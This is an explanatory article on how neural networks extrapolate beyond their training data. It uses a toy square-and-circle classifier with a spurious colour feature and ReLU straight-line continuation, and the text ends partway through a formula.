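# How Neural Networks Extrapolate Beyond Their Training Data, and What Toy Classifiers with Colour and Other Spurious Features Show

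## What extrapolation means and when it counts as sensible

In machine learning, extrapolation is prediction on inputs outside the range that the training data could have covered. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on labelled examples. Once trained, the network returns an output for any input of the right size, including inputs unlike every training example. Anyone who uses it therefore needs to know what it returns for such inputs and whether that output can be trusted.

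### A small image classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a neural network might sort pictures into squares and circles. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels and shows a single shape on a black background. Three numbers give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, so the network receives 2,352 numbers. The designer wants the network to classify by shape, but in the training set every square is green and every circle is red.

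The network processes these numbers in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and outputs max(0, sum), which makes it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer omits the cut-off at zero and gives one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(square) = exp(z_square) / [exp(z_square) + exp(z_circle)]

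Logits of 2 for square and 0 for circle give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The two probabilities add up to 1 for every possible picture, so the network has no output that means "neither".

Training starts from random weights. The training loss measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the examples. The picture with logits 2 and 0 contributes 0.13 if its label is square and 2.13 if its label is circle. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how a small change would alter the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In the notation of Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

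(1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where f_θ is the network, L is the loss on a single example and the sum runs over the N examples x_i with labels y_i. No other picture enters the sum. The outputs for all other pictures are a by-product of weights that training chose for the sake of these N.

### Support and convex hull

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. In the example, the support contains green squares and red circles at every position and size that the picture generator can draw, including many that appear in no training picture. A network therefore extrapolates when it classifies a red square, but not when it classifies a green square in a new position.

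"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is a wider term than extrapolation. If squares appear in half the training pictures but in nine tenths of the pictures in use, the distribution has changed even though no picture falls outside the support of the training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two situations because mathematical guarantees exist when, for every kind of input, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training stays below some fixed limit. For inputs that training could never produce, that ratio is infinite, and predictions can be arbitrarily bad without further assumptions.

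The definition is exact for a toy generator but vague for photographs, because nobody can write down their support. If camera noise follows a bell curve at each pixel, every possible picture has some tiny probability density, so the support strictly includes all of them. In practice, "support" has to mean the region that carries nearly all of the probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), instead defines interpolation as prediction on inputs similar to the training set and extrapolation as prediction on dissimilar ones. The notes add that a training set can have "holes", such as missing breeds in a collection of cat and dog photographs, so an input can be new without being outside the overall range of the data.

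A rival definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples with no negative weights. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition and noted that it makes extrapolation necessary even when test and training data come from the same distribution.

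Balestriero and his co-authors explain this geometrically, starting from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N exceeds it. At 100 dimensions the threshold is already about eleven trillion examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Real images behaved the same way, with the share of test images inside the hull falling exponentially as the experimenters included more pixels, both for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for photographs (CIFAR and ImageNet). Switching from pixels to the internal numbers of a trained network helped little. With 10 of the network's 512 internal numbers, 95% of the MNIST test digits lay inside the hull, but with 30 only 14% did, and none of the CIFAR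 test images did.

Classifiers do very well on these test images, so being outside the hull does not mean a classifier will do badly. The squares and circles illustrate this without any asymptotics. Suppose that each colour value is either fully on or fully off. Every picture is then a corner of a 2,352-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. A green square one pixel to the left of any in the training set is therefore outside the hull, as are a red square and a picture of random dots.

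An input inside the hull can also be unlike the training data. The average of a green square and a red circle lies in the hull, but it shows both shapes superimposed, which never happens in the generator's images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*. All the test photographs lay outside the hull, at distances between 1% and 27% of its diameter. When they replaced each photograph with the nearest point of the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements were vague blends that people would also struggle to name.

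Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that Balestriero and colleagues had computed the hull in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy, and in that small space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. An image's distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than whether it was inside the hull. He and Balestriero's group disagree about whether networks interpolate, but neither finds that the hull marks where networks fail.

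Measuring distance from the training data can also miss new inputs. If a network relies on colour, its internal representation of a red square may be close to those of the red circles in the training data, and so on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The support definition at least classes the red square as new. Both sets of terms are still in use. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites the hull argument as a motive for methods that aim at "out-of-support" prediction.

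### A new value, a new combination, a new kind of thing

A blue square gives the network an input value that did not occur in training. The blue channel is zero in every training picture, and gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Under plain gradient descent, the weights on the blue inputs therefore keep their random initial values, and a blue square reaches the rest of the network through these untrained weights.

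A red square combines a colour and a shape that each appeared in training, but never together. Netanyahu and colleagues call such inputs "out-of-combination" and treat them as a special case of inputs outside the training support. This case can be more tractable, and they prove that a predictor can fill in missing combinations if training covers enough of the others and the true function has a simple product structure. The squares and circles fail the coverage condition because training includes only two of the four pairings. The red square is also a conflict input, meaning that two features that always agreed in training point to different labels.

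Random coloured dots are unlike anything in the training set, and the questions "which colour?" and "which shape?" have no answer for them. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes near out-of-distribution inputs, which are close to the edge of the training data and hard to detect, from far ones, which are easy to detect. By this distinction, the dots are a far input, and the red square is a near one because it differs from the training pictures in only one respect.

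Extrapolating correctly requires an assumption about what can change in an input without changing its label. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. It assumes that an invariant part c and a changing part s together generate the image, that the label depends only on c, and that only s leaves the training support. If s affects few pixels, as when a cow stands on the moon instead of on grass, c is recoverable however strange the background is. When s affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, c is recoverable only if the change is moderate and the classes look sufficiently different.

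For the red square the whole difficulty lies in deciding which part is which. With shape as c, the picture belongs with the squares; with colour as c, it belongs with the circles, and the training pictures fit both readings. (*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, from 2026, states the general form: infinitely many processes agree on the training range and disagree outside it.)

 

### Correct, cautious, predictable

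Sensible extrapolation can mean that a network's output is correct, cautious, or predictable.

Xu and colleagues measure correctness by the extrapolation error, the average of the loss ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x outside the support, where f is the network and g the true function. This measure only works if a true function exists outside the support. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine curve with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two nearly coincide between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, so the same continuation can be right for one task and badly wrong for the other. The designer's intention supplies g for the red square, but nothing supplies it for random dots, so correctness is the wrong standard for them.

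A cautious network avoids one-sided probabilities where the training data give no guidance. If the training set has equal numbers of squares and circles, the most cautious output is 0.5 for each. Kang and colleagues call this kind of output the optimal constant solution, meaning the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. A network that is cautious on average can still be confident on some unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Valdenegro-Toro, a network trained on MNIST digits has very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

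An output is predictable if a person who knows the training data and the type of network can state it before running the network. This is a weaker requirement than correctness, because a predictable output can still be far from the true value. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits small ReLU networks to the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, such a network extends its outermost straight piece indefinitely. If that piece matches the curve's height of 9 and slope of 6 at x = 3, the network returns 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

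An output can be correct, cautious or predictable without being all three. When Kang and colleagues added more and more noise to photographs of cars, the average output of a CIFAR-10 classifier drifted towards the class frequencies of the training set. That is cautious and, once one knows the pattern, predictable, but it is incorrect because the pictures still show cars. For the blue square, one training run may yield "square" and another, from different random starting weights, "circle". The first output is correct, but nobody could have reliably predicted it. A network that relies on colour may give a red square a 0.99 probability of being a circle, which is neither correct nor cautious, but is easy to predict if one knows about the colour rule.

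Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough training data that cover all directions from the origin. The claim in Valdenegro-Toro's notes that failure under extrapolation is "almost guaranteed" is therefore too strong as a general statement, though it is a reasonable warning to engineers.

### What makes a feature spurious

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network was accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted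 the label, which showed that it was using location. Shape was the intended feature, the one the designer wants the classifier to use. Location was a spurious feature, because it predicted the label in training but not reliably afterwards. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious if neither causes the other and the correlation arose by chance or because a third quantity drives both. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them closely and found four other senses in use. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm.

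The senses often coincide. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token radiology technicians place at the corner of an X-ray. The token's position differs between hospitals, so it misleads the detector on scans from new hospitals. The token also has nothing to do with the lungs, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

In other cases, a correlation is spurious in one sense but not in another. Mentions of minority groups online have a stable correlation with abuse, so a toxicity filter that exploits it can generalise, but it also censors harmless posts by members of those groups. A model that screens job applications by closely imitating human recruiters may reproduce their prejudices. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer expects of a model and is rarely a property of the data alone. Even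 generalisation has to be defined relative to a particular distribution, because every correlation fails under some conceivable one.

In the squares-and-circles example, colour is spurious in the generalisation sense if red squares turn up in use. It is irrelevant only because the designer wanted the classifier to sort by shape. It is doubtful that using colour is un-human, since a person who had seen only green squares and red circles might well sort them the same way, and the toy classifier harms nobody. Generalisation is the most useful sense for studying extrapolation, because it can be tested once someone has said where the classifier will be used.

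Xu and colleagues point out that a spurious correlation leaves some combinations of features out of the training data, as when camels appear only in deserts. If colour and shape are completely correlated, so that no training square is red, then all red squares lie outside the support of the training data, and whatever the network returns for them is extrapolation. If the correlation is partial, with say one square in twenty red, then red squares lie inside the support and the training loss penalises mistakes on them, though only lightly. A classifier that fails on red squares in this case is making errors on rare but familiar inputs, and giving those examples more weight could in principle correct it. This correction isn't possible under complete correlation, because the training data contains no red squares.

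## Why training data leave the answer open

Green squares and red circles fit a shape rule and a colour rule equally well, and more pictures of the same two kinds will not distinguish between the rules. The same problem arises whenever the training data cover only part of the range of inputs a model will receive. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar and colleagues call the covered part the training window and work out how reliably any procedure can use examples inside it to identify the process that produced the labels.

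### What examples inside the window can settle

Suppose that one of two known functions, P₁ or P₂, generated the training labels. Each label is the function's value at x plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The two functions are observationally equivalent to within ε if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε:

√E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ≤ ε

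This definition does not restrict how the functions behave outside the window. One can add to any P₁ a term that is zero inside the window and grows at any rate outside it. The new function matches P₁ perfectly in training but can differ from it by any amount elsewhere.

A test, in this setting, is any procedure that takes n labelled examples from the window and names one of the two functions. Comparing training losses is a test, and so is cross-validation, which fits each candidate to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Proposition 1 of the paper says that, on the less favourable of the two functions, no test is right with probability above

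Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε / σ

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

A test's success rate on the less favourable function cannot exceed its average over both, so it is enough to bound the average. For a given set of inputs, the two functions predict two lists of n labels, separated by a distance S (the square root of the summed squared differences). If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best test picks the list nearer to the observed labels and is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). This probability rises ever more slowly as S² grows, and the average of S² is at most nε², so the average success rate is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

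With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, a hundred examples give t = 0.5, and the best possible test is right about 60% of the time. Ten thousand examples give t = 5, and the test is right about 99% of the time. As long as ε is above zero, enough data from the same window can make the test right nearly every time.

If ε is zero, t is zero for every n and the bound stays at 50%. This is the case for the shape and colour rules when the two features are completely correlated. Both rules then produce exactly the same training sets, so the noise makes no difference. A test that returns "shape" with probability p when the shape rule is right also returns "shape" with probability p when the colour rule is right. Its chance of being correct is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, and these cannot both exceed one half. If the correlation is only partial, ε is above zero and enough examples will distinguish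 the rules, although a trained network may still follow the wrong one.

A network that always follows colour still averages 50%, because it is right whenever colour is the intended feature and wrong whenever shape is. The 50% therefore does not mean that a network picks each rule half the time. The network follows colour because of something other than the data, whether its design, the training method or the random starting weights.

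### A wave or a polynomial

The root-mean-square difference between the sine curve and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial is 0.0016 from −π to π, and about 230 from π to 3π. With label noise of 0.1, Proposition 1 implies that telling the two apart with 90% reliability would take at least about 25,000 examples from the first interval.

Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on 128 noise-free values of the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. The networks had five hidden layers of 256 units and used the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. Some took x as input, while others took the pair (sin x, cos x), known as Fourier features. They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of the true function's average absolute value, so a model that always outputs zero scores 100%.

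Both kinds of network had an error of 0.3% inside the window. Beyond it, the network with Fourier inputs still had an error of 0.3%, but the one with raw inputs had an error of 155.9%, which is worse than always predicting zero. Training on the polynomial's values instead made little difference to the raw-input network, whose error against the polynomial beyond the window was 100.5%.

The Fourier inputs work because they place every x on a circle. The points 0.5 and 2π + 0.5 have the same sine and cosine, so every test input matches a point in the training range, and the network no longer has to extrapolate. The comparison favours the Fourier network, since one of its two inputs is already the answer. The two inputs also build in a period of exactly 2π. If the polynomial had been the true process, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

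A second experiment used the functions x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between, but at x = 10 they reach 100 and 262,144. The training set had 150 examples between 1 and 2 with noise of 0.2, and the test range was 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, and taking the logarithm of y alone does the same for 4^(x−1).

| Source of the data | Model | Scales | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
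|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | straight line | log x, log y | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | straight line | x, log y | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| x² | neural network | log x, log y | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| 4^(x−1) | straight line | x, log y | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | straight line | log x, log y | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | neural network | x, log y | 1.5% | 100.0% |

According to the paper, neither experiment demonstrates Proposition 1. The sine data had no noise, and in the second experiment t is about 11, so the bound is practically 100% and rules nothing out. The right scale for the straight line fit slightly better inside the window. The experiments do show that small differences in fit can accompany very large differences in extrapolation, and that the choice of inputs and scales can determine which continuation a model produces.

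### What supplies the missing assumption

In Aguilar and colleagues' framework, the modeller makes an assumption about the process in three places. The feature map φ converts the input into the quantities that the model receives. The label map ψ sets the scale on which the model predicts. The model class is the set of functions h that training can choose from to connect the two. The final prediction is

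f(x) = ψ⁻¹(h(φ(x)))

For the power law, φ and ψ are both logarithms and h is a straight line. Training finds h(log x) = 2 log x, and exponentiating gives x² at every positive x, inside or outside the window.

The neural network in the table received the same logarithms and failed, so a correct feature map is not enough. The training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 on the logarithmic scale and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the network still has to extrapolate. Its tanh units level off for large inputs, while the target keeps rising in a straight line. ReLU units, which continue in straight lines, might have suited this target better.

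For the target sin(x)·cos(2x), the more flexible model, a neural network, extrapolates better than linear regression. The target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x can produce the sin 3x term. Linear regression on those four features had an error of about 82% beyond the training window. The neural network, which can in effect multiply features together, had an error of 2.5%.

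Even with the right map and a suitable model class, a network needs enough examples. In a test with several periodic inputs whose effects multiplied together, the network needed roughly 4^d examples for d inputs. With four inputs, a network trained on 81 examples predicted worse than a constant guess at the mean, while one trained on 625 explained 98.8% of the variation beyond the training window. In a related test, applying the correct map to only one, two or three of four inputs gave larger errors than applying it to none. Using a frequency 10% too low raised the error beyond the window about thirtyfold, although the fit inside the window was no worse.

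In principle, a network could learn the right map itself. To test this, Aguilar and colleagues used sequences whose labels repeated with a fixed period, and gave three network architectures a position signal with four adjustable frequencies. All three fitted the training window perfectly. Beyond it, their average errors ranged from 7% to almost 100%, and the spread between runs suggests that only some runs found the period. With a signal fixed at the correct period, all three architectures had average errors of at most 0.2%.

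The same pattern appears in real data. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of a planet's orbital period a weighted sum of the logarithms of its orbit size and its star's mass. A linear regression on those logarithms, fitted to 1,881 planets close to their stars, predicted the periods of 481 more distant ones with an error of 3.8%. A neural network's error was 60.9% with the same logarithms and 79.0% with raw values. In another experiment, small networks trained on yeast DNA to recognise protein-coding stretches were tested on the tuberculosis bacterium. Two standard versions scored 0.46 and 0.45, where 0.5 is chance, and a version with features based on the three-letter genetic code scored 0.75. The paper reports a similar gain for tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

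### Pretrained models and the format of their input

Using a model that someone else has trained might seem to avoid such choices. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes TabPFN, a neural network for tables that its developers trained on many synthetic datasets. A user supplies labelled and unlabelled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

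On the sine task, TabPFN's error beyond the window was 226.2% when the table contained x, and 0.1% when it contained sin x and cos x. TimesFM, a model pretrained to forecast time series, had an error of only 8.9% on the plain sequence, and Fourier features lowered it to 1.0%. But when the sequence came from the Taylor polynomial, TimesFM again continued it as a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Pretraining had presumably biased it toward periodic continuations, which helps only when the process is periodic.

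Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, examined why the format matters so much to TabPFN. They tested whether version 2 could continue the signals sin(nt), for n from 1 to 24, given only sin t as input. It succeeded for odd n and failed for even n. The times t and π − t have the same sine, so the model cannot distinguish them. The target is the same at both times when n is odd, but has opposite signs when n is even. Adding cos t gave each point in the cycle its own pair of values, and the model then recovered the even signals too, though its accuracy declined gradually as n rose. They conclude that TabPFN works much like a retrieval system, matching new rows to similar rows in the table.

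Retrieval does not extend a trend. After 800 points of a linear or exponential rise, the model's forecasts for the next 200 stayed close to the range of those 800. Hoo and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which split each synthetic table at random into examples and questions, so the answers usually lay within the range of the examples. This also explains why logarithms did not help TabPFN on x², where its error was 85.4% with them and 80.3% without. A logarithm brings distant inputs closer to the training range but, unlike the circle, does not bring them inside it.

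More training rows don't help much with extrapolation either. In *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark of tables that computer programs generate from arithmetic problems, larger tables raised the accuracy of TabPFN 2.5 from 16% to 62% on randomly held-out rows, but only from 3% to 8% on rows beyond the training range. PySR, a program that searches for formulas, solved most of the problem families exactly, including the rows beyond the range. Versions 3 and 3.5 of TabPFN appeared in 2026, and these results may not apply to them.

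### A little data past the boundary

Examples from just outside the window can be far more informative than more examples from inside it. Take again two functions with ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, and suppose that the gap between them grows with a slope of 1 from the boundary onwards. Over a strip of width 0.1, the gap grows from 0 to 0.1, with a root-mean-square value of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. Fifty examples spread over the strip give t ≈ 2.0, enough for the best test to pick the right function about 85% of the time. Inside the window, the same reliability would take at least 1,700 examples.

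Aguilar and colleagues use this to choose a feature map. They fit every candidate inside the window, then keep the one with the lowest error on the strip. They tested the method on noisy sine data between −π and 0, with Fourier features, two sets of polynomial features and raw x as the candidates. Cross-validation inside the window picked the Fourier features in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Validation on data between 0 and π picked the Fourier features every time.

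That strip was as wide as the window, so it held more than a little data. With 100 examples, a strip a fifth as wide as the window still led to the correct choice 99% of the time, and one a twentieth as wide did so 90% of the time. With a strip a fortieth as wide, the rate was 78%, slightly below that of cross-validation.

Climate modelling is a realistic case, because nobody has observations from the future. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simulations of a cold climate and tested them on simulations up to 8 degrees warmer. Warm air can hold much more water vapour, so raw humidity values in the warm climate exceed anything in the cold one. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a fraction of the maximum, stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates. With this and similar conversions, the networks kept high accuracy across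 climates. Beucler and colleagues chose among possible conversions using a climate halfway between the coldest and the warmest, much like validation on a strip.

For the squares and circles, a few labelled red squares would serve the same purpose as the strip. The colour rule and the shape rule give different labels to every red square, so one correct label is enough to tell them apart. But that label can be used to select a shape-based classifier only if at least one of the trained candidates follows shape.

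### The no-free-lunch theorems and the reply to them

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s are older but similar results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Any guessing rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time, including the rule of always expecting the opposite of what came before.

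The standard objection is that giving all histories equal weight amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. That assumption makes learning impossible, so all methods do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this objection and defend the weaker claim that every rule that maps data alone to predictions fails in some situation where another rule would succeed. They add that many standard methods take a model as input along with the data, and that one can justify such a method relative to its model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no model has an absolute justification.

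Proposition 1 assumes much less than the no-free-lunch theorems. It involves only two candidate functions rather than every possible labelling, and both can be smooth and simple, like the sine and its Taylor polynomial. Assuming that the world is regular removes the no-free-lunch problem, but both candidates can still remain possible. Data from outside the window can decide between them, whereas if every labelling were equally likely, more data would not help predict the remaining labels.

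Ordinary assumptions about the world do often supply the right continuation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods outperform others if simpler problems are assumed to be more probable. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that most real problems are simple and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. In their experiments, the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained language models tended to do the same. Networks designed for images also learned to predict airline delays and advertising clicks from tables rearranged as pictures.

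Other assumptions are more specific. Netanyahu and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of a picture, suits problems where a familiar pattern appears in a new place. Their own method predicts the value at a new point from a training point and the difference between the two. It chooses the training point so that a similar difference already occurs between points in the training data. Both parts are then familiar and only their combination is new, so Netanyahu and colleagues' theorem on missing combinations applies. Under its conditions, the test error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error.

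The reply is weaker for the red square. Goldblum and colleagues' argument concerns problems that a method cannot learn, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails. A preference for simplicity would break the tie between colour and shape, but the simpler rule may not be the one the designer wants. A classifier can find the colour of these pictures by adding up the red and green channels, whereas telling a square from a circle requires comparing pixels in different places.

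## Straight-line continuation in ReLU networks

A network's architecture limits how it can extrapolate before training begins. A ReLU network can only compute functions made of straight pieces, and far enough from the training data, it stays on one of those pieces indefinitely.

### From units to straight pieces

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its weights and b its bias. The unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output w·x + b. Both are straight-line formulas. Take a network with one input and two units:

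f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

When x is below 0, both units are off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, so f(x) = x. Above 1, both are on, so f(x) = 2 − x. Neither unit switches again after x = 1, so the output keeps falling with slope −1 as x increases.

The same reasoning applies to deeper networks. Once we fix which units are on, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector, and these steps combine into one, f(x) = Vx + a. This formula holds for all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern. Those inputs form a region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Networks with convolutions and pooling also have this structure.

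Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use these facts to prove that every ray from the origin ends in a single region. A ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains every point between them. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the network's output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

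### How soon the output straightens

That argument doesn't show how far out the last switch occurs. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues gives a rate, under stronger assumptions. It assumes a two-layer, infinitely wide network trained from random weights by gradient descent, with squared loss and infinitely small steps. In this limit each weight barely moves. The prediction for a new input then depends on its similarity to each training input, as measured by the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed throughout training.

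For a direction v, a distance t and a further step h, the theorem compares the network's average slope over that step with a final slope β_v:

| [f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h − β_v | < ε, once t is of order 1/ε

The deviation from a straight line therefore shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so it is about a tenth as large ten times farther out. This rate comes from the biases. At distance t, a unit receives t(w·v) + b, so it can still switch farther out only if |w·v| is below |b|/t. With random weights, the share of such units falls in proportion to 1/t.

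In practice, a ReLU network's output along a given direction becomes nearly a straight line almost immediately outside the training range. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their outputs along thousands of random directions outside that range. The R² of these fits, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99.

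Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extend the linear result to fully connected ReLU networks with any number of layers. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds an exception close to the origin, where an infinitely wide network extrapolates quadratically if the training data lie elsewhere. This is consistent with ReLU networks being piecewise linear, since infinitely many linear pieces can form a curve.

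### Leaving a parabola

If the network fitted to y = x² between −3 and 3 leaves that range with slope 6, it continues along the line 6x − 9 and predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The error is (x − 3)², which is 2% of the true value at x = 3.5 and 25% at x = 6. A real network does slightly worse if its last piece is a chord of the parabola rather than a tangent. If its last bend is at x = 2.5, for example, the slope is 5.5 and the prediction at x = 6 is 25.5.

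More training data from the same range does not stop a ReLU network from continuing in a straight line outside it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha and colleagues fitted the parabola with networks of twelve hidden units, which can bend in at most twelve places. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 10, 25 and 150, the networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 bends, while the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends, but however well they are placed, the network is still straight beyond the last one.

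The same limit applies to other curved targets. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable training settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though not overall.

### Other activations and products of units

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. A sigmoid unit levels off in both directions, so a sigmoid network does too, though not necessarily at a sensible value. Rocha and colleagues trained one on the same parabola, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

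GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is less obvious. A single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network grows on one side only. But units with positive input weights grow to the right, and units with negative input weights grow to the left. The simplest pair shows the effect:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2)

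The error function erf approaches 1 for large positive x and −1 for large negative x, so the sum behaves like |x|. Rocha and colleagues' network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of different widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides. The other, which had only positive input weights, levelled off on the left.

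Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their activation function resembles the target function. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function, provided the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Polynomial networks get their curvature from multiplication. In the design Wu and colleagues analyse, each layer applies ReLU units to the original input and multiplies the results, element by element, by the previous layer's output. Far out along a ray, each factor is a linear function of distance, so a product of N factors is a polynomial of degree at most N. A suitable network can therefore follow a parabola outwards.

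Wu and colleagues also state that a degree-two network recovers a quadratic target exactly if the training data contain one point along each axis and its mirror image. As stated, this cannot be true for every quadratic. The functions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ agree at all such points, so no training method could tell them apart using only those points. At best, the condition is sufficient for quadratics without cross terms.

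### Coverage of directions

A ReLU network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear target correctly. If the target is x and all training inputs are positive, x and |x| fit the data equally well, and the network can represent both. Ordinary linear regression does not have this problem because it cannot represent |x|.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for a network to learn a linear target, g(x) = β·x, at every input. The condition is that the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. The network's prediction at every input then converges to β·x as the number of examples grows, under the assumptions of Theorem 1. A companion result shows that 2d examples are enough in d dimensions if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

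Xu and colleagues tested the condition with linear targets. Extrapolation errors were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs were always negative or a single input had the same value in every example. The squares and circles from the first section are an example of the last case, because their blue channel is always zero.

They count the combinations that a spurious correlation leaves out as a gap of this sort too. To see this, code colour as +1 for green and −1 for red, and shape as +1 for square and −1 for circle. The training set contains only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on one line through the origin. The red square is at (−1, 1), in a direction that the training set does not cover. Any rule of the form

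a·colour + (1 − a)·shape

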